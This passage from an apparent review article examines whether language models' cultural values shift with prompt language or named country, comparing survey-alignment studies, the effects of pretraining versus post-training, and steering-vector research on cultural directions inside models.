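The models rated both excitement and calm higher in English than in Chinese, and used more words for both when they described an ideal state. This looks like a general increase in positivity rather than a shift towards American ideals, which should have raised excitement more than calm and perhaps lowered calm.

The models' preference for calm over excitement, however, was slightly stronger in Chinese (4.72 − 4.12 = 0.60 points) than in English (4.93 − 4.52 = 0.41), as research on people predicts. Their word choice showed the same pattern, with high-arousal words making up about 19% of the high- and low-arousal emotion words they used in Chinese and 35% in English.

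But the subtraction may be misleading because the ratings were so close to the top of the scale. When asked in English, ERNIE gave low-arousal emotions the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 runs, and GPT-4o's average must have been about 4.86. Neither model could rate calm much higher, however much its excitement ratings rose. If the scale had gone higher, the 0.19-point difference between languages might have disappeared.

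Hu and colleagues attribute the perfect score to post-training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner. They call this "Service Persona Camouflage" because the manner would hide any underlying cultural tendencies. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the models before and after post-training. Agreement bias could also produce top ratings for everything pleasant. Either way, we can't tell from the ratings how strongly the model prefers calm to excitement.

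The models did distinguish between emotions in another task, where they chose between faces with bigger and smaller smiles. When asked which face they would rather be, they picked the bigger smile 73% of the time in English and 65% in Chinese. This fits the American preference for excitement. But they were also more likely to pick the bigger smile in English when asked which face was more excited or which was happier, and the human research found no cultural difference in which face looks more excited. A general preference for bigger smiles in English would explain all three results.

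### Results by country of origin

The developer's country predicted the models' scores even less well than prompt language did. The Chinese models differed from the American ones in the expected direction on four of the ten measures in the table and in the opposite direction on the other six.

Again, part of the pattern comes from ERNIE giving higher scores in general. It gave higher ratings than GPT-4o for blame of both the individual and the group, and rated both kinds of emotion as more desirable. After subtracting one blame score from the other, ERNIE's answers leaned 0.28 points further than GPT-4o's towards blaming the group, as one would expect of a Chinese respondent. On categorization, where the score is already a difference, ERNIE's answers were much less relational than GPT-4o's.

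The drawings of success and failure fitted the cultural stereotypes better. When asked to show themselves achieving an important goal, DALL-E produced 113 high-arousal positive images and 2 low-arousal positive ones, while iRAG produced 79 and 41. DALL-E also produced more high-arousal negative images of failure, 25 compared with iRAG's 9.

Hu and colleagues treat the conflict between images and text as a lack of coherence. But DALL-E and GPT-4o are different models, as are iRAG and ERNIE, so a conflict between their outputs doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent. The comparison also includes only one image model and one text model from each country, so a difference between DALL-E and iRAG may have nothing to do with one being American and the other Chinese.

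### What the three studies support

These results show that prompt language can change a model's answers, sometimes in the direction that research on bilingual people predicts. They don't support the stronger claim that language models have one profile in English and another in Chinese.

ERNIE shows the difficulty best because it appears in all three studies, though in two versions. Its attributions changed with the language every time, and so did its choices in both studies that used the circles task. Its choices on the triad task shifted in the opposite direction, so only some of its results could fit a second, more Chinese profile. GPT's results are also mixed. In Chinese, GPT-4 gave more weight to situations. GPT-4o's tendency to blame the individual did not change significantly, but its triad choices became more relational.

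The evidence that models express a more interdependent self when asked in Chinese comes mostly from Lu and colleagues. Sun and Wang hardly tested this, and Hu and colleagues concentrated on thinking style and emotions. Luther and Brown found that switching to Chinese lowered individualism scores on Hofstede's survey in four models but raised them in two, which makes it doubtful that the effect is general.

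All three studies are weakest at showing that their results hold when the questions are reworded. MIT Sloan (2025) describes the original patterns as consistent, but most of the effect disappeared in the reply, which changed the items and instructions the most. Hu and colleagues used one wording per task. None of the three studies compared two independent Chinese translations of the same questions, so a shift that appears only in Chinese could come from a particular translation rather than the language.

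## Does a country's language bring answers closer to its people?

A model may answer a question differently in Turkish than in English without its Turkish answer being any closer to what people in Turkey think. The studies of Chinese and English mostly tested whether answers shift in the direction psychologists would predict. A stricter test compares a model's answers in each language with survey answers from the people who speak it. In most studies that do this, naming a country in the prompt brings the model's answers closer to those of its people than switching to its language does, but one large study found that the two help about equally.

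### Moving and moving closer

Suppose that people in a country average 5 on a ten-point question, and that three models answer it in English and in the local language:

| | English | Local language | Shift | Distance from people, English | Distance from people, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

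All three answers shift by a full point, but only Model 2's gets closer to the local average. Model 1's answer crosses the average and ends up as far away as it started. The gain, meaning the distance before the shift minus the distance after it, is 0 for Model 1, 1 for Model 2 and −1 for Model 3.

Even a positive gain may have nothing to do with the country. If people in a neighbouring country average 4, Model 2 has moved a point closer to them too. So it also matters whether answers to Turkish prompts match people in Turkey better than answers to, say, Hindi prompts do.

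### Ten models in eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of prompt language with country prompts. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked 10 models, mostly from 2024, all 24 of Hofstede's questions and 39 from the World Values Survey. They asked them in 11 languages, each paired with one country, such as Hindi with India and Portuguese with Brazil. First-language speakers checked the translations. With four kinds of prompt and 12 runs of each, they collected 332,640 responses.

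The main analysis left out prompts that specified no perspective. Given these prompts, models switched between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4, for instance, rated leisure time as either very important or not at all important, explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need any.

The other three prompts asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human" in the local language, as a person from the country in the local language, or as a person from the country in English. The numbers below are average correlations with people's answers:

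| | Language only | Language and country | Country, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries, Hofstede's dimensions | .10 | .28 | .53 |
| Differences between countries, World Values Survey | .23 | .38 | .44 |
| Match with the target country, World Values Survey | .47 | .57 | .55 |

For the first two rows, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté took one question or dimension at a time and tested whether the models gave higher answers for the countries where people also give higher answers. For the third, they took one country at a time and compared the pattern of the models' answers across 23 questions with the pattern of people's answers there. Naming the country helped more than using its language on every measure. Doing both worked less well than naming the country in an English prompt on the first two measures, and barely better on the third.

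Switching languages changed the models' answers roughly as much as naming a country in English did, but the changes matched real differences between the countries much less closely. On Hofstede's questions, the standard deviation of the answers averaged 21% of the mean across languages and 15% across named countries. On the World Values Survey, the figures were 16% and 18%.

### The pull of four countries

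Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. When only the language of the prompt changed, the average correlations with these four countries were .68 to .75, and no other country exceeded .35. When the prompts told the models in English to answer as a person from a particular country, the correlations with the same four were .60 to .73, and no other country exceeded .39. For example, when told to answer as an Indian person, the models gave answers that correlated at .20 with those of Indians and .72 with those of Americans.

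Japanese people answer these questions similarly to people in the other three countries. All four countries also share a secular, self-expressive position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so "American" would be too narrow a label for the default here.

The models mostly gave moderate answers, but their answers on some topics were progressive. They put the environment ahead of economic growth in 98% of replies, whereas more than half of people in Egypt, Japan, Russia and the United States put the economy first. The models gave an average rating of 8.7 for how justifiable homosexuality is, where 10 means always justifiable, while people gave an average of 4.6. Models targeting Brazil averaged 9.9, while Brazilians averaged 5.0.

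The results in the third row of the table depend heavily on these four countries. For the other seven, the average match was only .29 with language alone, .42 with language and country, and .39 with the country in English. An average of about .5 combines countries that the models match well with countries that they match poorly, whichever prompt is used.

### What language does add

Prompting in the local language still helped. For the ten countries other than the United States, answers to an English prompt that names no country correlate at an average of .35 with people's answers. Switching to the local language raises the average to .44, naming the country in English raises it to .52, and doing both raises it to .54. By this calculation, switching languages provides about half the gain of naming the country. It improved the match for eight of the ten countries, all except Germany and Russia.

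Much of the gain was not specific to the country, though. Turkish prompts produced answers that correlated at .28 with those of people in Turkey, but Hindi prompts gave .30 and Arabic prompts .33. Answers to Chinese prompts also matched Germans' answers better (.81) than answers to German prompts did (.76). Changing the prompt language seems to have moved some answers away from the English default without reliably moving them towards those of people in the matching country.

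Using a country's language worked best on questions about religion and sex. On a scale where 1 means very important and 4 not at all important, the models rated religion at 1.9 in Arabic and 3.4 in Chinese. People average 1.0 in Egypt and 3.3 in China, which is the same order. DeepSeek-V3 reversed the order, with 3.5 in Arabic and 3.0 in Chinese. On casual sex in Japan, where the models were much more permissive than people, combining Japanese with a country prompt brought the answers closest to people's.

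For most of these questions, the models answered official translations, which differ in meaning. The German survey describes casual sex as intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic one describes it as sex outside marriage. People in each country answered the local wording, so asking a model in that language makes the comparison fairer. But some of the resulting gain in similarity may come from asking the model and the people the same question, not from any link between language and values.

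### Four newer models

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 101 World Values Survey questions. They used 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and Spanish in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Each model answered each question once per prompt, giving 21,008 answers in total.

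Besides a language-only prompt, they tried three ways of naming a country. The user could mention being from there ("I am from Mexico"), ask the model to answer as if it were from there, or ask how someone from there would answer. The table shows the gain over the model's own answers in English with no country, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
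|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −.005 | .007 | .031 | .073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −.010 | .018 | .019 | .019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .012 | .038 | .059 | .075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −.034 | −.007 | .020 | .034 |

In the language-only condition, the answers shifted by an average of .105 to .137, but three of the four models ended up slightly further from the people who speak the language. This resembles Model 1 in the invented example, where a clear shift produced no gain. The averages probably include the English-speaking countries, where a language-only prompt is the same as the baseline, so the effect of changing languages may be somewhat larger than these averages.

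Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, where all three country prompts gave about the same result. GPT-5.4's gain of .073 removed about a fifth of its original distance from people. No prompt could have removed all of that distance, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree.

Wedgwood and colleagues wrote the country prompts in the local language too, so we can't tell from their study whether a country prompt works better in English. Their results show what naming the country adds when the prompt is already in the local language. Gemini's score also calls for some caution, because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts and often refused in Arabic.

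They also tested three models built for particular languages, and the results suggest that text in a language is not enough to convey its speakers' values. When asked to predict people's answers in the three Arabic-speaking countries, the Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from those answers (−.022), while the four larger models moved closer by .036 to .121. The Hindi model Airavata gained .031 for India, about the same as Claude but a third of GPT-5.4's gain. YandexGPT gained only .010 for Russia. Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters each, so their size may matter more than their training language.

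### Languages with one country and languages with many

Danish and Dutch should be good tests of whether language alone brings answers closer to a country's people, because most speakers of each live in one country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared them with English and Portuguese, using three OpenAI models and three sizes of Google's Gemma.

The researchers asked a model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write their replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then classified each reply as for or against. The researchers treated the share in favour on each topic as the model's values and correlated these shares with those in real populations. The prompt did not say where the ten people lived, so the prompt's language was the only clue.

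In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch. In Danish, three leaned towards the United States, and in Portuguese, none did. If a language helped because it was clearly associated with one country, Portuguese should have helped least, since its speakers are divided mainly between Brazil and Portugal.

Models with better language skills didn't reliably match local values more closely either. Gemma models that scored higher on language tests did match more closely in all four languages. OpenAI's higher-scoring models did so only in English, and in Dutch they matched less closely. Rystrøm and colleagues added the OLMo models in the published version of the study and again found no consistent relationship between language skills and matching local values.

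The whole comparison is noisy, because the models often gave different answers when the researchers repeated a topic with new wording. Noise puts a ceiling on how well a model can match anyone:

highest expected correlation = √(model's consistency × people's consistency)

For example, if a model's repeated answers correlate at .30 and repeated samples of people at .75, the expected correlation between the model's answers and people's can't exceed .47, even if the model's underlying values match theirs exactly. The best scores Rystrøm and colleagues observed were around .4, and a model's consistency predicted its match with people better than its language skills did. Some of the apparent failures may therefore reflect unstable answers more than American values.

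When countries share a language but their people answer a question differently, even a better model can't match all of them from the language alone. Suppose that people in Argentina average 4 on some question and people in Mexico average 6. A Spanish prompt that names neither country gets one answer for both. An answer of 5 is one point off for each country, and any answer closer to one is further from the other. The average error can't fall below half the gap between the two countries' averages.

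English has the same limitation. A Kenyan who writes to a model in English uses the same language as someone in Ohio, so matching the user's language doesn't change the model's default. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Kenya was among the countries where asking for a prediction helped most. Jordan had the best result for three of the four models, even though its language-only prompts were the same as those for Egypt and Morocco. Naming the country may still not be enough. Eriksson and colleagues found that models missed the differences in everyday norms between Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

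### Where matching the language helps

The strongest evidence that a country's language brings answers closer to its people comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions, covering eight languages and ten countries. After seeing five examples of the format, each model estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. A score of 1 means the estimates exactly match a country's real percentages.

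They compared English with the local language under three conditions: with no country, with an instruction to answer as a member of the country's population, and with that instruction plus five examples of its people's real answers. The local language improved the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. These are some of the scores for the first two conditions:

| | No country, English | No country, local language | Country, English | Country, local language |
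|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, average of models | .812 | .837 | .836 | .859 |
| China, GPT-4 | .815 | .853 | .825 | .872 |
| China, GPT-5 | .835 | .860 | .895 | .898 |
| Germany, average of models | .841 | .861 | .861 | .877 |
| Germany, GPT-4 | .847 | .877 | .874 | .894 |
| Germany, GPT-5 | .883 | .880 | .913 | .913 |

On average, switching to Chinese helped as much as naming China in English, and the same was true for German and Germany. Doing both helped about twice as much as doing either. The gains of .02 are larger than they look because the scores vary little. For example, DeepSeek-R1's English answers scored .897 for the United States, one of its best matches, and .786 for Egypt, one of its worst.

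Each model's ranking of countries hardly changed when Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used different examples, so these results are not specific to one prompt. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also cite a 2023 study by Yong Cao and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT matched local values on Hofstede's survey better in the local language than in English.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Liu and colleagues tested whether the local language brings answers closer to a country's people than English does, and it usually did. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté emphasized that language has less effect than a country prompt. Their data also show a gain over English for most countries, so both studies suggest that language can help, and they differ mainly on how much.

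The measures also respond to different changes. A score for each country separately can rise even if the model gets no better at capturing how countries differ. Suppose a model puts 90% of people on one option in English but spreads its percentages more evenly in every other language. Its match with Chinese people would improve in Chinese, and its match with Germans would improve in German, because people within each country disagree a lot. A correlation across countries would not improve, because the same change would happen everywhere. This may explain some of the gains that Liu and colleagues found. They could test it by comparing the model's Chinese answers with those of Germans and its German answers with those of Chinese people.

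The choice of model matters, but it can't fully explain the conflict between the two studies, because both tested GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 matched China better when asked in Chinese than when told in English to answer as a Chinese person. In the other, its answers followed differences between countries better with English country prompts (.39) than with language alone (.20). The task or the measure must therefore account for some of the conflict.

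GPT-5 is the newest model in the study by Liu and colleagues, and its results are closer to the sceptical ones. Once the prompt named the country, switching languages added .003 for China and nothing for Germany, though it added .024 for Germany when the prompt also contained real German answers. The language may help newer models less because they can use the country's name in English, but one model is weak evidence for a trend. Luther and Brown's mostly older models also gained more on average from China's name than from a Chinese prompt.

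Finally, the average effect depends on which languages are tested. In the data from Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the local language improved the match most for India and Turkey, where the default English answers were far from people's own, and least for Brazil, Germany and Russia. Liu and colleagues left out countries where the survey used more than one language. This makes the test cleaner but excludes places such as Singapore, where the language of a prompt is a poor indicator of the person's background.

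### Knowledge or stereotype?

A country prompt can bring answers closer to a population's because the model has learned what people there think, or because a popular image of the country happens to be right. These explanations are hard to separate for religion. When told in English to answer as someone from the country, the models in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study rated the importance of religion at 1.1 for Egypt, 2.3 for the United States and 3.3 for China, with lower numbers meaning more important. The real averages are 1.0, 2.3 and 3.3. The ratings are very close, but anyone with a rough idea of the three countries would get the order right.

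Questions where a country's popular image is wrong are more informative. The models gave Japan the highest score of the 11 countries for acceptance of unequal power, which fits its reputation for hierarchy, but the country's published score is the fourth lowest. Only 17% of answers aimed at the Netherlands listed good manners among the most important qualities for children to learn, compared with 81% of Dutch people. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also missed the unusually high trust in institutions that people in China report and overestimated how optimistic Argentinians and Colombians are about science.

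Some of the text the models wrote was openly stereotyped. Asked for a Dutch person's view of an ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". Such details suggest that some of the numbers that follow the text come from stereotypes, though they don't prove that those numbers are wrong.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models understated the differences between countries on Hofstede's survey. This suggests that stereotypes don't fully explain the models' answers, since we would expect stereotypes to exaggerate those differences. Ten models answered as people from 20 countries, in 20 languages. Their scores for the countries were all close to each other and to the middle of most dimensions, while the published scores for the real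 countries are far apart.

A flat portrait can look accurate by accident. India had the smallest error of the 20 countries, but its real scores are close to the global average, so a model that gave every country the same average answers would also have done well on India. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a ratio:

ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ model's distance from the country

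Guessing the global average every time would give a ratio of 1. The models scored 1.99 for the United States and above 1 for only four other countries (Germany, Japan, India and Spain). For the remaining 15, including China (0.87), Egypt (0.80) and Bangladesh (0.59), the global average would have been a better guess than the models' portraits. The unknown constants in Hofstede's formula may have distorted these ratios, but they can't explain why the portraits are so similar, because a constant moves every country's score by the same amount.

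The models usually portrayed a country's people more accurately when prompted in that country's language. American models portrayed Chinese people more accurately in Chinese and Americans more accurately in English, but Chinese models showed the opposite pattern.

When models are asked to answer as people from different countries, their answers can vary too little between countries on most questions and still exaggerate a few well-known differences. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, the models' answers to English prompts that named a country varied slightly more between countries than people's answers do on the importance of religion (41% of the mean, compared with 37%). On whether homosexuality is justifiable, they varied only half as much (29%, compared with 59%). Naming a country can also make answers that were already close to its people's less accurate. When Wedgwood and colleagues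 asked Qwen to predict the answers of people in Great Britain, Canada and the United States, its answers moved further from the real ones in all three countries. GPT-4o's answers had also moved away from those of Finns when Tao and colleagues named Finland.

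## What inside the model sets the default and responds to language?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, and either could produce the Western default. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually with comparisons or ratings of its replies (preference optimization).

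If the training text is the main cause, base models should already lean towards Western answers, and models built on the same base should stay similar however their developers post-train them. If post-training is the main cause, the lean should appear or grow during that stage and vary with the examples and ratings used. Both could also contribute, each affecting different answers.

### Before and after post-training

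*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared nine open models at different stages, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The researchers measured how far each model's answer probabilities overlapped with each country's answers. The numbers below show how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three other countries, in percentage points:

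| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

All the models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before post-training, and closer to Americans' afterwards. The comparison with Germany and Australia did not change significantly, so the models did not become specifically American.

This supports the post-training explanation, but base models are hard to test. A base model may answer multiple-choice questions partly at random, and random answers can closely resemble those of a divided population. Post-training may have revealed a lean that the pretraining text had already produced.

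Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, a series of assistants built on it. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions as thousands of individual respondents from 12 countries, based on short descriptions of their values and backgrounds. Ziaei divided the spread of the model's answers within each country by the spread of people's answers there:

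| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference optimization | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The first stage removed about half of the overall spread and created a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Some of the lost spread was probably noise, since the base model's answers varied more than people's. But the base model's answer distributions were closer to people's than those of the ten other off-the-shelf models, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

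These ratios don't measure closeness to the West, because a model could make all Nigerians sound alike without making them sound American. The gap was almost absent in Qwen 3.5 9B, so post-training doesn't inevitably produce it.

Political tests show a similar change. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites David Rozado's finding that most chat models lean left while their base models are comparatively neutral. But post-training doesn't push every judgment the same way. Its effects were mixed in Borah and colleagues' study of local customs.

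### How examples and ratings change values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of training examples greatly affected the model's stance on immigration. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral reply rose by .38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral reply rose by only .01, while that of a supportive reply rose by .15. WildChat contains replies from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so the Llama model may have learned to do the same.

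Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference optimization changes values little after supervised fine-tuning, but one method they tested raised support on climate change questions by .27. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during preference optimization.

Even a modest imbalance in the training examples can make a model lean strongly toward one group. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on mixtures of the majority answers of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions covered in training, the models generally leaned further toward one group than the examples did. For instance, if 70% of the examples gave Democratic answers, the model would side with Democrats on more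 than 70% of the questions where it matched either party. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

The study compared American groups rather than countries, but a Western majority in post-training data could have a similar effect. The preferences also passed to smaller models trained on the larger ones' output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. This could help explain why assistants from different companies resemble each other, to the extent that they are trained on each other's text.

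### What remains from pretraining

Other preferences seem to come from pretraining. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* also tested a reward model, a program that scores an assistant's possible replies during preference optimization. The researchers gave it 554 questions such as "Which country has the best flag?" and ranked countries by the scores their names received as answers. The ranking correlated at .93 with Americans' opinions of those countries in a 2017 poll.

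But the language model trained with those scores did not end up with the same ranking. Its ranking stayed close to those of other models built on the same base model. The researchers suggest that post-training has little effect on questions unlike those used in it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models can themselves inherit preferences from the pretrained models they are built on. The researchers gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible word. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

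One developer trained two reward models on the same ratings, but the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. Meta and Google are both American, so the developer's country can't explain the difference. Because reward models guide post-training, their scores can also pass on a preference from pretraining, which makes the effects of pretraining and post-training harder to separate.

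Cognitive biases follow a similar pattern. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models built on the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. There is also some evidence that a model's cultural alignment depends partly on the mix of languages in its pretraining text. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues for this finding.

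The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Post-training has its clearest effects on contested opinions, which developers and raters are likely to care about, so it is a plausible source of progressive answers about immigration or violence against women. Pretraining may matter more for associations that post-training rarely addresses, perhaps such as treating an American as the default person. Testing this would require varying the two stages separately and giving each resulting model the same cultural measures.

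Differences between countries' training methods could also produce different defaults. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) compared two American models with two Chinese ones, using statements from an online debate site. On all six Hofstede dimensions, the two groups differed in the same direction as the published scores for the United States and China. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese ones tended to disagree.

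This is more evidence of national differences than most studies have found, but the comparison used only statements on which the two groups disagreed. Selecting those statements exaggerates the size of the difference but doesn't determine its direction. Each group also answered in its own country's main language.

### Concepts shared across languages

Research on models' internal workings suggests that many concepts take the same form inside a model whatever the language. This makes it less likely that a model has separate values for each language.

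Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. They tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. In each language, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

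The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and "small" is a much simpler idea than duty or loyalty. But Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also found very similar features across languages in models they trained on different mixtures of languages. Language-specific processing emerged in the later layers (the successive steps through which a model processes a text).

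The concepts a model shares across languages are not necessarily culturally neutral. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues as evidence that these concepts lean towards English, but also cites researchers who argue that they belong to no particular language. If the concepts do lean towards English, a model could answer in fluent Turkish while relying on associations it learned mainly from English.

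If a concept such as authority works like "small", what a model learns about it in one language should affect its answers in others. For example, in *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on additional text that encouraged compassion for animals, and the change carried over to every language they tested. Similarly, *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching the prompt language changed the size of models' bias towards benevolent answers but never reversed it.

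Even if a model uses the same concepts across languages, its answers can still depend on the language of the prompt. That language can change which concepts become active because it suggests where the user lives. A Chinese prompt might activate the same concept of family more strongly than an English prompt would. A habit such as choosing higher numbers in one language could also arise in the later layers, where the model selects its words.

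A model's answers can shift with the language without forming a second cultural profile. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared the positions that models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages. These positions varied by language, but the direction of the shift depended on the topic. For example, Chinese answers were not consistently to one side of English ones. A model with a separate political outlook for each language would probably show a more consistent pattern across topics.

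### Cultural knowledge that language alone doesn't bring out

When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". It correctly answered "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model contained the local information, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it out.

To measure this gap, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from another country. For instance, a question might ask whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They compared two prompts, one in English that began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia", and one in the local language that named no country:

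gap = probability of the local answer with the country named in English − probability of the local answer with the local language alone

In the version that Veselovsky and colleagues published in 2026, the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in most of the models. In the 2025 preprint, it reached 68 points for a small multilingual model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 37 points with 8 billion parameters and 20 points with 70 billion.

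Adding a single cultural clue (the name of a local dish, city, currency or object) also greatly reduced the gap. This fits the behavioural evidence that naming a country usually changes answers more effectively than using its language.

However, naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and, in another language model's ratings, more stereotyped.

### Finding a cultural direction

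Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the part of the computation that makes an answer local. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called its hidden state. They ran Gemma 2 9B on a question in a language such as Russian and saved the hidden state at the last word after one layer. Next, they ran the English version and replaced its hidden state at that layer with the saved one.

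The Russian question labelled its answers with letters and the English question with numbers, so the researchers could tell whether the replacement carried over a finished answer or only the cultural setting. In early layers, the English context overrode the replacement. In late layers, the model gave the Russian question's answer letter. Between about layers 23 and 30, it more often chose the Russian name but used the English question's numbers, so the replacement had apparently carried over the setting without the finished answer.

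The next step was to isolate that setting as a direction, also called a steering vector. The researchers averaged the hidden states for prompts that named the country, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without it. Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that two questions gave these invented results:

| | With "I live in Turkey" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
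| Question 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Question 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |

The direction is (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0). To apply it to a new question, the researchers add it to the hidden state while the model writes its answer:

new state = old state + strength × direction

With a strength of 2, a state of (1, 5) becomes (5, 5). The model then continues as if part of its internal state had come from a prompt that mentioned Turkey, although the actual prompt doesn't. A negative strength moves the state in the opposite direction, which made answers more American.

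The table shows the share of local answers on four sets of questions. The first and last columns of numbers show the results without steering.

| Questions | No country | Direction from all four sets | Direction from names only | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .43 | .80 | .67 | 1.00 |
| Names | .61 | .74 | .75 | .91 |
| AI-written cultural questions | .56 | .61 | .64 | .79 |
| CulturalBench | .75 | .77 | .77 | .86 |

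A direction found using only names also improved answers about cities, so it captured more than a list of names. Directions found in English also worked in other languages. The average of several other countries' directions, which can't contain much specifically Russian information, raised the share of local answers for Russia from .55 to .69. This average may make the model rely more on the place its prompt language suggests.

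A simpler explanation is that the average direction just means "not American", since one of the two options was always American. The researchers found a similar improvement when they offered answers from several cultures, which makes this explanation less likely. They still call their evidence for a universal direction preliminary.

For cities, steering with the direction from all four sets closed about 65% of the gap between naming no country and naming one, but it closed only 16% for CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. These results are good evidence that models can apply some local knowledge across languages, but they don't show much about whether models share the values of local people.

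### Moving values together

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used a similar method for values in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. They compared the probabilities of the two options, which avoids the refusals that can occur in written answers.

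They tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 or 4 billion parameters each. To find a direction, they paired each situation with its two options, such as the secular and the traditional one, and averaged the differences between the resulting hidden states. No country appeared in these pairs. They then added the direction at four layers and measured how far the model moved on each axis of the map:

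spillover = movement on the other axis ÷ movement on the intended axis

A spillover of 0 would mean that the two axes move independently. The averages were .72 for Llama, .77 for Gemma and .81 for Qwen, so moving Llama one unit on the intended axis also moved it about .72 units on the other. Adding a detailed country profile to the prompt reduced Llama's spillover to .53 but had less effect on Gemma's and Qwen's.

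The axes are also related in people, with a correlation of .474 across countries. Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect this relationship. That is plausible, but a correlation and a spillover ratio measure different things, so they don't show that the link is equally strong in people and models.

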